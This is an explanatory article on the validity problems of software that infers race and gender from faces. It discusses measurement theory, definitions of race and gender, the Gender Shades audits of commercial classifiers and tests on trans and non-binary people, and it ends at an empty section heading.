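# Inferring race, gender and other sensitive characteristics from faces and other data: the validity problems

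## What it means to infer race or gender from data

Demographic inference is the use of software to assign people a race, a gender or some other characteristic that they have not stated. The input may be a photograph, an X-ray, a name or an address. The output is usually one word, often with a percentage. Shops and advertisers use the software to count customers by gender. Researchers use it to look for discrimination in records that do not include race, and some police forces have used it to pick members of an ethnic minority out of a crowd. Most of the characteristics inferred are protected attributes, meaning the law forbids or restricts treating people differently because of them.

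Much of the argument about software that infers race or gender concerns error rates. Calculating an error rate requires a right answer to compare against, and for race and gender it is often unclear what the right answer is or who gets to decide it. A program that matches strangers' guesses 99 times in 100 predicts those guesses very well. Whether it also measures race or gender is a question of validity, and answering it requires some knowledge of the software and more thought about what "race" and "gender" refer to.

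*Facial Recognition Technologies* (Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of face software that often go under one name. Face detection finds any face in an image and draws a box around it. Facial recognition identifies the person, either by checking one image against another (as when a phone unlocks) or by searching a gallery for a match. Facial analysis assigns attributes such as age, expression or gender. Automated gender recognition is facial analysis that outputs a gender label, nearly always "male" or "female".

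Inferring a person's race from a photograph first requires a list of races to choose from, whereas whether two photographs show the same person is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

### How a classifier gets from a face to a word

Rekognition, an image service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, is a typical commercial system. A customer sends in a photograph and gets back a set of attributes. AWS's *FaceDetail* reference page lists a box around the face, a confidence level from 0 to 100 that the box holds a face, and attributes that include gender alongside beard, emotions, sunglasses and an open mouth.

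Most modern classifiers go through the same steps. After detecting a face, the program crops the photograph to the box around the face, turns the face upright and scales it to a standard size. A neural network then converts the pixels into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, training sets. No number in the list corresponds neatly to a feature such as nose width or hair length, but faces that the network processes similarly get similar lists.

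Next comes scoring. For each class on offer, the program multiplies every number in the vector by a weight for that class, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the vector, w the list of weights and b the constant. A further formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose a face scores 2.0 for "female" and 0.5 for "male". Then

p(female) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5) = 0.82

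and the program outputs "female" with 82% confidence. Because the probabilities have to sum to one over the classes on offer, a system with two classes divides every face between those two. Its developers can suppress answers below some confidence level, but that doesn't give the system a third class.

Developers start with more or less random weights and run labeled photographs through the network. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network gives each photograph's label a higher probability. After many adjustments, the network does well on new photographs, provided they resemble the ones it was trained on. Developers call the labels the ground truth. They are the only information about race or gender used in training, and a wrong label affects the weights as much as a right one. So the 82% means, at best, that about 82 of a hundred similar faces with that score carried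 the label "female".

Each of those labels came from a person. The person in the picture may have ticked a box, or a paid annotator may have looked at the photograph and chosen from a list. Developers also copy labels from documents, where a clerk made the choice, or from the hashtag under which somebody posted the image. The origin of a label is often hard to trace. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) tried to trace the race labels in the most famous dataset in research on biased algorithms, the records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. Jeff Larson, one of the journalists who had used the records to show racial disparities in a risk score, told them he did not know how the county had classified people. Police records in general may rest on self-identification, state records or an officer's observation, and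 one person's race can change from record to record within a single jurisdiction. The origin of labels in face datasets is also unclear, and different sources often disagree about the same face.

Amazon says on AWS's *Gender* page that the male or female prediction is based on the physical appearance of a face in one image, and tells customers not to use it to determine anyone's gender identity. A male actor wearing a long-haired wig and earrings, for instance, might be labelled female. The company recommends the feature for aggregate statistics, such as the percentage of women among a social media platform's users.

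### Reliability and validity

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) urged computer scientists to adopt the social sciences' long-established vocabulary for this situation. A construct is something one wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status. An operationalisation is the procedure that turns the construct into recorded values. Income is one operationalisation of socioeconomic status, but a crude one, since an artist with a fortune and no salary would be recorded as poor. Income is used here as a proxy, an observable feature that stands in for the unobserved one.

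Even height, which anyone can see, takes some assumptions. A single reading equals the true height plus an error:

ĥ = h + ε

If the errors average out to zero, the average of many readings converges on the true height, h. But Jacobs and Wallach cite research in which both men and women overstated their height on dating websites, men more often and by more. With errors like these, collecting more profiles only increases confidence in an average that is too high.

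The same holds for Amazon's advice about totals. Counting users by gender from their photographs gives accurate totals if the errors cancel out. If the software misclassifies women as men more often than men as women, and the two groups are the same size, the totals will be wrong no matter how many photographs it analyzes.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different labellers, agree. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it claims to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) distinguishes the two by type of error, with random errors reducing reliability and systematic errors reducing validity. A measurement can do well on one and badly on the other. Ten annotators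 may all call Amazon's actor a woman and all be wrong about the actor's gender. A finished classifier normally returns the same answer for the same file every time, so that consistency proves very little. Running it on twenty different photographs of one person is a better test.

The distinction between reliability and validity also affects what to do about a bad measure. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) points out that an unreliable measure may be based on a sound idea that needs better execution, while an invalid one may be measuring something else fairly well.

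Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, each of which can be applied to a gender classifier. Face validity means that the outputs look plausible at a glance. Content validity requires the procedure to cover the whole construct and nothing else, and since people understand gender in several ways, the developers should at least say which understanding they mean. Convergent validity requires the outputs to agree with other, already validated measures of gender. Discriminant validity requires that they not correlate with something else, such as make-up or skin colour, more strongly than gender itself does. Predictive validity concerns whether the outputs are related to facts outside the model that should be related to gender, and hypothesis validity concerns whether they support the theories about gender that they should. Consequential validity covers what happens to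 people when the outputs are used. All of these are matters of degree, so no single test can establish that a classifier is valid.

Developers usually report accuracy on a fresh batch of labelled photographs, which is not one of Jacobs and Wallach's seven types of validity. It compares the output with more labels from the same source. Their most instructive example of what can go wrong is American hospital software that picked patients for extra care by predicting their future costs and treating those costs as a measure of need. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black, because Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same needs. Better predictions of cost would not have helped. Comparing two models that share the same flaw does not help either. For example, risk scores that count arrests as crimes will tend to agree with one another.

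### One person, several right answers

What, then, is the construct behind the label "female" or the label "Black"? There are several candidates for each.

*Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), a report by an expert panel of the US National Academies, offers useful definitions. Sex is a cluster of bodily traits: genitals, secondary sex characteristics, gonads, chromosomes and hormones. Medical staff usually assign it at birth from the genitals alone. A person's traits may not all match the same sex, and the panel cites an estimate that 1.7% of people have an intersex trait. Gender identity is a core part of a person's sense of self. Gender expression is how the person signals gender through appearance and behaviour, including hair and clothes. Perceived gender, which other people ascribe on sight, has to be added to these definitions. The panel criticises surveys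 that use a single question for both sex and gender, because some respondents cannot tell which of the two they should report. A program that outputs one word without asking the people it classifies has the same ambiguity.

Race has at least as many parts. In *The multiple dimensions of race*, the sociologist Wendy Roth (2016) argues that the word is a proxy for several distinct but correlated variables, and that the choice among them can significantly change what a study finds about inequality. Marisol, a hypothetical New Yorker born in the Dominican Republic, illustrates how much the values of these variables can differ for one person.

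| Dimension | Who or what supplies the value | Marisol's value |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | Marisol, in answer to an open question | Afro-Dominican |
| Racial self-classification | Marisol, on a form with fixed boxes | Hispanic |
| Observed race, from appearance | A stranger in the street | Black |
| Observed race, after interaction | An interviewer who has heard Marisol's name and accent | Hispanic |
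| Reflected race | Marisol's belief about what others see | Black |
| Phenotype | Physical features | Brown skin, tightly curled hair |
| Racial ancestry | Family history or a genetic test | West African and Spanish |
| Sex assigned at birth | Birth record | Female |
| Gender identity | Marisol | Non-binary |
| Gender expression | Hair, clothes, manner | Short hair, men's suits |
| Perceived gender | The same stranger | Man |

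A classifier that returns "Black, male" for Marisol's photograph agrees with the stranger's judgment of race and gender, but not with the box marked on the form, the birth record or Marisol's own account of gender. Further analysis of the photograph cannot show which of these answers to score the classifier against. Hanna and colleagues note that phenotype and race observed from appearance are more or less the same for computer vision, since the software has only visible features to go on.

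Some of the labels also change when the face does not. Until 1960, interviewers judged people's race for the American census. The census then began asking people to classify themselves, so the same column recorded a different variable. The 1997 federal standard counted people with origins in the Middle East or North Africa as White. A 2024 revision gave them their own category, whose boundaries combine geography with national origin, according to the National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025). A classifier trained on the older labels would now misclassify these people under the revised standard.

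Perceived race is sometimes the right thing to measure, rather than a poor substitute for self-description. A landlord who turns away Black applicants acts on the race he perceives, not on how they describe themselves. Hanna and colleagues, adapting Roth's scheme, match race observed from appearance to the study of racial profiling, and self-classification to population statistics and rates of illness. *Capturing Complexity in the United States* (2012) used both self-identified and ascribed race and found more complicated patterns of advantage than can be seen when the two are treated as interchangeable, which is the usual practice.

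### What "social construct" means, and the alternatives

Critics of race and gender classifiers often begin from the claim that race and gender are social constructs. They mean that social practices, which could have been different, create these categories and set their boundaries, not that the categories are imaginary. A social category can have real effects, just as a banknote can buy things even though its value depends only on what people do with banknotes.

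The philosopher Sally Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, defines gender and race by social position. On her account, a person is a woman if three conditions hold. First, others regularly observe or imagine that she has bodily features they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction. Second, the society's dominant ideology marks people with such features for positions that are in fact subordinate. Third, these two facts contribute to her actual subordination in at least some respect. The definition of a man replaces the female role with a male one and subordination with privilege. A group is racialised when features that people take as signs of ancestry in some region of the world play a similar part in placing its members above or below others. Haslanger writes that Italians and the Irish were once racialised groups in the United States but no longer are.

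Haslanger offers these definitions as tools for fighting injustice and says openly that they revise ordinary usage. One odd result, which she accepts, is that a female whom nobody subordinates is not a woman in this sense. The Ethics Centre's *Big Thinker Sally Haslanger* records another complaint, that the definition fails people who identify as women but whom society does not perceive as women. Even readers who share these doubts can accept that belonging to the category depends on how a society treats people, which a photograph doesn't show. Her first condition does involve appearance, so software trained on strangers' judgements may detect part of it. But the condition must hold "regularly and for the most part", over years of encounters, and a photograph records only an instant.

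Biologists define sex differently. In *What are biological sexes?*, Paul Griffiths (2021) defends the standard definition in evolutionary biology, under which males make small gametes (sperm, in humans) and females make large ones (eggs). This definition suits biologists' purposes and applies to species as different as worms and whales. Griffiths adds that it leaves the sex of some individuals unclear and is poorly suited to deciding whether someone is socially or legally a man or a woman.

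With race the biological position is more contested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race* entry, scientists and philosophers agree in rejecting the old picture of separate races, each with its own inherited essence. Some philosophers defend a more modest view, on which races are populations with statistical differences in their genes and no sharp edges. Quayshawn Spencer argues that population genetics has found five such populations and that the American government's racial categories map onto them. Michael Hardimon (2012), in *The Idea of a Scientific Concept of Race*, defines a race by a distinctive pattern of inherited visible traits together with descent from a founding population that was geographically separate and reproductively isolated. The usual objection is that the number of races depends on the researcher. Ask the computer for four genetic clusters and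 it returns European, Asian, Amerindian and African groups; ask for two and only the African and Amerindian ones remain. Defenders answer that the borders between species are vague too, and biologists keep the concept of a species because it is useful. That seems a fair answer as far as it goes, though usefulness for tracing human evolution is no guarantee of usefulness for labelling photographs. (Whether success at predicting race from medical images is evidence for any of these views is a separate dispute.)

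### The argument against reading race and gender from faces

The critics' case, in its general form, is short:

1. The output of a classifier depends only on the features of the image and on what training took from the labels.
2. Those features do not make anyone a member of a race or a gender.
3. So the output measures how much a face resembles the faces that were given the label, and whether the person belongs to the category is a further question.

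Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna (2021) argue in *Auto Essentialism* that automated facial analysis revives ideas of essential difference that colonial governments once enforced. In *Facing Identity*, Santo (2024) objects to the common remedy of adding more varied faces to the training data, because it assumes that facial features encode identities.

Premise 1 only describes the machine. Premise 2 depends less on the philosophical disputes than one might expect. It is true on Haslanger's account, and also on the biologists' account of sex, since having a certain jaw does not make anyone male. It is also true on Hardimon's definition of race, which requires descent from a particular population, which a picture does not show. The hardest case for the critics is Joshua Glasgow's view that races are simply large groups that stand out by certain visible traits, such as skin colour. But Glasgow says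 only that members of the group have these traits "to a disproportionate extent", which leaves room for members who lack them. So the critics can rely less on social construction than they usually do. Premise 2 fails only where the construct is visible appearance itself, as with phenotype.

The more serious problem is with what follows from the conclusion. Scientists routinely measure things through their correlates. A mercury thermometer measures temperature by the height of its column, and doctors infer sex from chromosomes with great success even though, as Griffiths insists, chromosomes do not define sex. If most people who look a certain way say they are women, then resemblance to faces labelled "female" is evidence that someone is a woman, even though resembling those faces is not the same as being a woman.

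I think this defeats the argument as a proof that such inference is impossible. But a defender of the inference still has to show that a correlate is valid for a given construct, population and purpose. Griffiths's own example shows why. The animal with two different sex chromosomes is male in humans and most other mammals, but female in birds. Someone who applied the mammal rule to birds would get every answer wrong, even if they read the chromosomes perfectly. Biologists avoid this mistake because they can check against gametes.

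A program that infers gender from hair length can mislabel a larger share of the people it calls women when it is used on a different population, even if the program itself hasn't changed. Suppose it labels everyone with long hair a woman. In a town where half the people are women, and 80% of the women and 10% of the men have long hair, 89% of the people it labels women are women. At a heavy metal festival where the base rate, the share of women in the crowd, is 20%, that figure falls to 67% if the same percentages of women and men have long hair. If half the men at the festival have long hair, it falls to 29%.

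Strangers' judgements can validate a classifier of perceived gender, but validating a classifier of gender identity requires asking the people concerned. How much their answers help depends on what the classifier is used for. A company that wants to know the share of women among its users can ask a random sample, compare the replies with the software's output and correct the total. If the company wants to decide whether one particular user is a woman, the sample gives it an error rate for users in general, which does not show whether the software is wrong about that user.

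## The Gender Shades audit of commercial gender classifiers

An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group of users. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) showed that this had happened with three commercial gender classifiers, and it drew wide press attention to an existing controversy over face software and race. Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft, one of the companies they tested. In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, Buolamwini (2019) told a congressional committee that she took up the subject after face software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask.

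Test photographs at the time showed mostly light-skinned people. In IJB-A, a US government test set of 500 public figures, 79.6% had lighter skin and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women members, and the African and Nordic populations lie near opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. The portraits also make an easy test, since the sitters cooperate and the pose and lighting vary little.

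A dermatologist rated each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest) and is used by doctors to judge skin cancer risk. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, because a rating made from a photograph can easily be off by one type. They preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and skin colour varies widely within each one.

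In April and May 2017, Gender Shades tested the gender classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on the portraits. The table gives the percentage of each group that the software misclassified.

| Company | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
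| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

For the darkest-skinned women, according to Buolamwini's testimony, the error rate reached 47%. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

### How a good average hides a bad result

IBM's software was right about 87.9% of the parliamentarians. That figure is an average of the four groups, weighted by their shares of the test set:

0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3 = 12.1

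The weights depend on whom the testers happened to include. With the same four error rates and the mix of people in IJB-A, the sum becomes

0.044 × 34.7 + 0.160 × 12.0 + 0.202 × 7.1 + 0.594 × 0.3 = 5.1

and IBM could have advertised an accuracy of 95% without changing the software. A classifier that got every darker-skinned woman wrong and everybody else right would do slightly better still on that mix, at 95.6%.

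Buolamwini and Gebru define their error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make it the share of wrong answers among the people the software labelled as women (or men). But IBM's group figures combine to give its overall error rate only if they are shares of the actual women and men, so the paper seems to have swapped two of its row headings. A customer would want to know both figures. IBM's software labelled 35% of the darker-skinned women as men, and 25% of the darker-skinned people it labelled as men were women. Because it mislabelled more of these women as men than men as women, a customer who used it to count the darker-skinned parliamentarians would have reported that 37% were women, when the true share was 46%.

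Differences in image quality were one possible explanation for the gap. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution than the African ones, and almost all the lighter-skinned people were in the European portraits. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, whose parliament had sharp, consistent portraits and members of every skin type. The gap remained, with Microsoft's software misclassifying 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else. This check is stronger for darker-skinned women, of whom there were about 150, than for lighter-skinned women, of whom there were only about 27.

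### The follow-up and the dispute with Amazon

The three companies released new versions within months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the portraits again in August 2018 and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, depending on the company. Microsoft's fell to about 1.5%. They also tested two companies that were not in the first audit. Amazon's Rekognition misclassified 31.4% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos misclassified 22.5%, although their overall error rates were only 8.7% and 6.6%.

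Matt Wood, general manager for artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services, called the research misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He objected mainly that it tested facial analysis but drew conclusions about facial recognition, a separate product with different technology and training data. *Note to Press*, from the American technology think tank ITIF, made the same complaint against the newspapers and added that police do not use software to determine the gender of people they meet.

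Buolamwini replied to Amazon that any system that analyses faces needs checking for bias, and that police can use gender to narrow a search, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Facial analysis and facial recognition also share a first step, because both must detect a face before they can process it. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reported that 26 researchers, including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientist at AWS, sided with the auditors.

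*Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (Qiu, Albiero and colleagues, 2021) tested whether gender errors go with recognition errors, using about 127,000 mugshot-style photographs of Black and white Americans. A false match, in which facial recognition mistakes one person for another, can lead police to the wrong person. False matches were less common in pairs of photographs where the gender classifier had got one person's gender wrong than in pairs where it had got both right. Failures to match two photographs of the same person were more common among people whose gender the classifier got right in some photographs and wrong in others. Amazon was therefore correct that a gender audit is a poor guide to false matches. Facial recognition's own error rates also differ by race and sex, but showing this requires tests of facial recognition itself.

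Amazon's second objection was that the auditors had counted every answer, including low-confidence ones, whereas Amazon recommended a 99% confidence threshold wherever a mistake could harm someone. ITIF pointed out that when IBM repeated the test on its own software, it found an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with the auditors' 16.97%. (ITIF attributes the higher figure to the first audit, but it comes from the second.) IBM's figure excludes answers below 99% confidence. IBM's own researchers, in work discussed below, counted all the answers on a very similar set of portraits and got 17.5%, so the auditors had measured correctly.

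A confidence threshold lowers the error rate by withholding low-confidence answers, so a fair report would include the number of people in each group who received no answer. In the first audit, IBM's confidence was close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but as low as about 0.75 for darker-skinned women, so a strict threshold would probably have excluded a larger share of darker-skinned women than of lighter-skinned people. Customers may also ignore advice about thresholds. An Oregon sheriff's office that used Rekognition for facial recognition told reporters that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold, according to Biometric Update.

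AWS also said the auditors had used an outdated version. The company's own test of the newer version, on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, showed no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. AWS gave no error rates and did not report results for women separately within each ethnic group, where the auditors had found the problem.

In an independent check, Qiu and colleagues found that by 2021 Rekognition's error rate for darker-skinned women on the parliamentary portraits had fallen from 31.4% to 3.3%. On the mugshots, however, it misclassified 7.1% of the images of Black women and 0.5% of those of white men. Microsoft's error rates were 3.7% and 0.2%. Qiu and colleagues suspect that companies may in effect have trained on the parliamentary portraits after the publicity. The researchers' own classifier, built without those portraits, misclassified 19.6%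 of the darker-skinned women in them. The commercial products had improved a great deal, but results on such a famous test set probably overstate the improvement.

### Skin tone, hair and make-up

The original audit did not show why the software failed. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that dark skin might go together with face shapes, or ways of displaying gender, that were rare in the training photographs. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, a team of ten nearly all at IBM, looked for the cause in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018). They reassembled most of the portraits and began by changing the skin colour.

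Lighter and darker skin in the portraits differed almost entirely in brightness, so the researchers could lighten or darken a face without changing its features. A quick method changed brightness by the same amount everywhere. A slower method, which produced more natural pictures, adjusted the distribution of brightness to match another skin type. IBM's classifier returns a score between 0 (female) and 1 (male). When the researchers lightened the faces of the darker-skinned women, the score changed by at most 0.1 for 87% of them with the quick method and 77% with the slower one. Darkening the faces of the 296 lighter-skinned women caused at most two new mistakes.

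Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect, which is a little too strong. With the more natural pictures, the software misclassified about 37 of the 212 darker-skinned women before their skin was lightened, and it classified nine women correctly only after lightening. Skin tone may therefore account for up to a quarter of the mistakes. Still, the software continued to classify most of the misclassified women as men after their skin was lightened.

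Hair length seems a better explanation, but it accounts for only a fraction of the gap. Of 33 misclassified darker-skinned women, 29 had short hair. IBM's software was right about 75% of the darker-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair. Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women in the sample (72%) than among the lighter-skinned women (46%). But if both groups had had the lighter-skinned women's mix of hair lengths, the software's accuracy for darker-skinned women would have risen by only about four points.

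The researchers then cropped the pictures so that no hair was visible. IBM's product did not allow this, so they trained other classifiers on cropped faces. One was 66% accurate for darker-skinned women and 81% accurate for lighter-skinned women. The gap can therefore arise without information about hair, but the experiment doesn't prove that IBM's product ignored hair. The difference between 75% and 92% suggests that the product did use it.

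For the last experiment, the researchers built a classifier whose workings they could inspect and trained it on photographs of celebrities. For each portrait, a program searched for the smallest part of the image that would produce the same answer by itself. This was usually the lips, eyes and cheeks for women, with the lips pink or red, and the nose and forehead for men. The researchers took this as evidence that lip and eye make-up strongly predicted "female", perhaps because celebrities wear more of it than other people. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiment on skin, because nobody added or removed make-up to see whether the answer changed. It also comes from a substitute classifier that got 30% of the darker-skinned women wrong.

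Balancing the training photographs by including more Black women does not seem to be enough to prevent these errors. Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020), in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, trained five neural networks on photographs with roughly equal numbers from most of seven racial groups. All five did worst on Black women, with an average accuracy of 75%. The training set contained 6,137 pictures of Black women and only 2,847 of Middle Eastern women, yet accuracy for Middle Eastern women was the second highest of any group of women, so the number of pictures of each group did not predict where the software would do worst. They suspect that differences in facial bone structure are the cause.

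### Testing against what people say about themselves

A later audit, *Face the Facts* (Owens, Freiburger and colleagues, 2024), used better labels because its 1,492 photographs came from psychology databases in which the people pictured had stated their own race and gender. It tested four systems between December 2022 and May 2023, by which time Microsoft and IBM had withdrawn their gender labels. Rekognition classified 98.4% of the faces correctly, Kairos 96.3%, Face++ 93.2% and Deepface, a free software package, 72.5%.

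All four systems did worst on Black women. Kairos misclassified 16 of 180 Black women and 6 of 151 Black men, while Deepface labelled only one Black woman in five as a woman. Among men, accuracy did not differ significantly by race in any system. So the best commercial products of 2023 made few mistakes on posed photographs with neutral expressions, but they still showed a much smaller version of the pattern that Buolamwini and Gebru had found. Companies update these products often, so these figures may not hold for the versions on sale in late 2026.

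Buolamwini and Gebru write that the companies' documentation did not specify whether "female" referred to sex or to gender identity. *Gender Shades* used "female" and "male" for people perceived as women or men. Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, assigned these labels based on each parliamentarian's name, title (such as Mr or Ms) and photograph. The audit therefore measured how often the software agreed with perceived gender, and showed that it agreed less often for darker-skinned women.

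Even so, the claim that these products served darker-skinned women worse is well supported, whether gender is defined by the annotators' judgment or by self-report. Politicians' names and titles are public, and the annotators probably gave nearly all of these people the same gender they would have given themselves. If ten of the 94 darker-skinned women whom IBM's software called men really were men, its error rate for the remaining darker-skinned women would still be 32%. The audit by Owens and colleagues, which used self-reported gender, supports the same conclusion.

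### Why equal error rates would not settle the matter

Suppose a company eliminates the gap, so that its software disagrees with the annotators about exactly 1% of the people in every group. It then predicts perceived gender equally well for everyone. How well it predicts the gender people state for themselves depends also on how often the annotators are wrong about that. Call the software's rate of disagreement with the annotators e, and the annotators' rate of disagreement with the people themselves d. Where everyone concerned identifies as a woman or a man, the software's error against their own answers must lie between two limits:

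|d − e| ≤ error ≤ d + e

If annotators are wrong about 0.5% of people, the software is wrong about at most 1.5%, and the choice of label hardly matters. Now take a group whose gender strangers misjudge 30% of the time. The software will be wrong about at least 29% of them. An audit like *Gender Shades* would not detect this even in principle, because it would count the software's agreement with the annotators' mistakes as success. (People who identify as neither women nor men fall outside the formula, and software with two labels is wrong about all of them.)

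Equal error rates across skin types would not show which features the software relies on. If 95% of women and 2% of men of every skin type wore visible make-up, a program that classified everyone wearing it as female and everyone else as male would misclassify 5% of women and 2% of men in each skin type. It would still lack what Jacobs and Wallach call discriminant validity, because it would be detecting make-up rather than gender.

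A gap in accuracy between groups also does not prove that a classifier measures the wrong thing, just as a thermometer that is inaccurate in the cold still measures temperature. The gap is a reason to look for the feature that works differently in the two groups, as the IBM researchers did.

Buolamwini also raised concerns beyond accuracy. She told Congress that labelling faces by race and gender risks treating social categories as natural facts, and can deprive people of the choice of how to identify themselves and whether to disclose it. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, quoted in Quartz's *AI experts are calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition*, asked how companies think about gender when they build it into their products. Training on more photographs of darker-skinned women can make the two gender labels more accurate for them, but the company still chooses the labels.

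## Gender classifiers tested on transgender and non-binary people

A company whose software offers only the labels "male" and "female" decides in advance which people it can classify correctly. This choice matters most to transgender (trans) people, whose gender differs from their sex assigned at birth. Many trans people are men or women. Others are non-binary, meaning that neither "male" nor "female" fully describes them, though some non-binary people do not call themselves trans. People whose gender matches their assigned sex are cisgender. *Gender Shades* did not examine trans people separately, so its results don't show how well the software worked for them.

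### What researchers took gender to be

Computer scientists have published work on gender classifiers since about 1990. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Os Keyes (2018) examined how these researchers understood gender. Keyes searched seven leading pattern recognition journals and conferences, chosen by H-index, a score based on how often other researchers cite their papers. From the abstracts, Keyes identified 58 papers from 1995 to 2017 that either developed a gender classifier or used gender as a test case for a more general method. Keyes then read each paper for explicit or implicit signs of three assumptions: that gender has exactly two categories, that a person's gender cannot change, and that it consists of visible features of the body.

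Of the 58 papers, 55 (95%) treated gender as binary, 42 (72%) as immutable and 35 (60%) as physiological. Among the 28 papers specifically about gender recognition, 82% treated gender as physiological. Many of the remaining papers took no position or relied on other features of appearance, such as lipstick.

The figure for binary gender is the most reliable of the three, because anyone can count a paper's labels. Deciding whether a paper treated gender as immutable took more interpretation. One paper Keyes cites as an example listed gender with age and race as "biological traits", which is weak evidence of whether its authors thought gender could change. Keyes also coded the papers alone, so there is no second reader's judgement to compare.

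Keyes found 12 more papers that used such classifiers to study people, mostly on social networks. None mentioned trans people or discussed how the software defined gender. One compared the software's results with Twitter profiles. Of the 2,433 users whose profiles contained words like "wife" or "girl", the software classified 82% as female. Of the 2,033 whose profiles contained words like "husband" or "dad", it classified 86% as male. The keyword matching may have caused some of the mismatches, since it would count a boy who mentions his mom as a woman.

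### The Instagram test

Keyes called for an audit using pictures of trans people, and a year later Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker published one, *How Computers See Gender* (2019). They asked seven queer, trans or non-binary acquaintances which words people use for their own gender, and chose seven words that were common as Instagram hashtags. These were #man, #woman, #transman, #transwoman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer (used by people who reject the usual categories) and #agender (used by people with no gender). They collected 350 photographs for each hashtag, 2,450 in all, from recent public posts. Each photograph showed a single clear face, at least three-quarters visible and without heavy filters.

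Google's service had no gender classifier, so the accuracy figures cover Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Clarifai, a small American company. "Male" counted as correct for #man and #transman, and "female" for #woman and #transwoman. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4 | 95.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
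| #man | 95.4 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 99.4 | 97.6 |
| #transwoman | 90.6 | 77.4 | 94.3 | 87.1 | 87.3 |
| #transman | 61.7 | 76.0 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 70.5 |
| #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the software labelled about three in ten of the trans men as female, compared with one in forty of the people tagged #man. If one person in a hundred were trans, with equal numbers of trans men and trans women, these errors would lower the software's overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

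Scheuerman and colleagues derived the zeros in the last row from the list of possible answers rather than measuring them. None of those answers could be correct for these people. Jezebel reported the same result from its own test of Rekognition, which misgendered everyone in a set of photographs of openly non-binary people.

Whether the zeros count as errors depends on what the label means. One genderqueer user wrote a caption telling readers, in capitals, not to use "girl" or "she", and every service with a gender classifier returned "female". That label is wrong as a statement of the user's gender, but it may well be right as a prediction of what strangers would assume, since the user evidently had reason to write the caption.

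### Hashtags as ground truth

A hashtag is better evidence of someone's gender than an annotator's guess, because the person usually chooses it. But the person who posts a photograph is not always the person in it. Photographers and clothes shops could also have used #woman, which had over 41 million posts on Instagram. The groups also overlap, because many posts carried two or more of the hashtags and a trans man may just write #man. If the #man group included trans men, the gap between trans and cisgender men is probably larger than the table suggests. Some people who use #transwoman or #transman may also be non-binary, although the study scored them as women and men.

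The choice of sample, by contrast, may make the average of 70.5% understate the software's accuracy for trans men in general. The study includes only people who said publicly that they are trans, so it leaves out those who keep it private, some of whom strangers never suspect are trans. People who document a transition on Instagram may also post pictures from its early stages.

With 350 pictures per group, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, far less than the 27-point gap between #man and #transman. The paper contains a few slips, but they do not affect the pattern. It lists only 100 #woman pictures for Microsoft, and it calls Microsoft the most accurate service for trans men, although Clarifai was more accurate by the paper's own counts. More seriously, the researchers did not break down the results by skin tone, which strongly affected error rates in *Gender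 Shades*. Nobody can do so now, because the researchers destroyed the pictures to protect the people in them.

### Sex, identity, expression or perception

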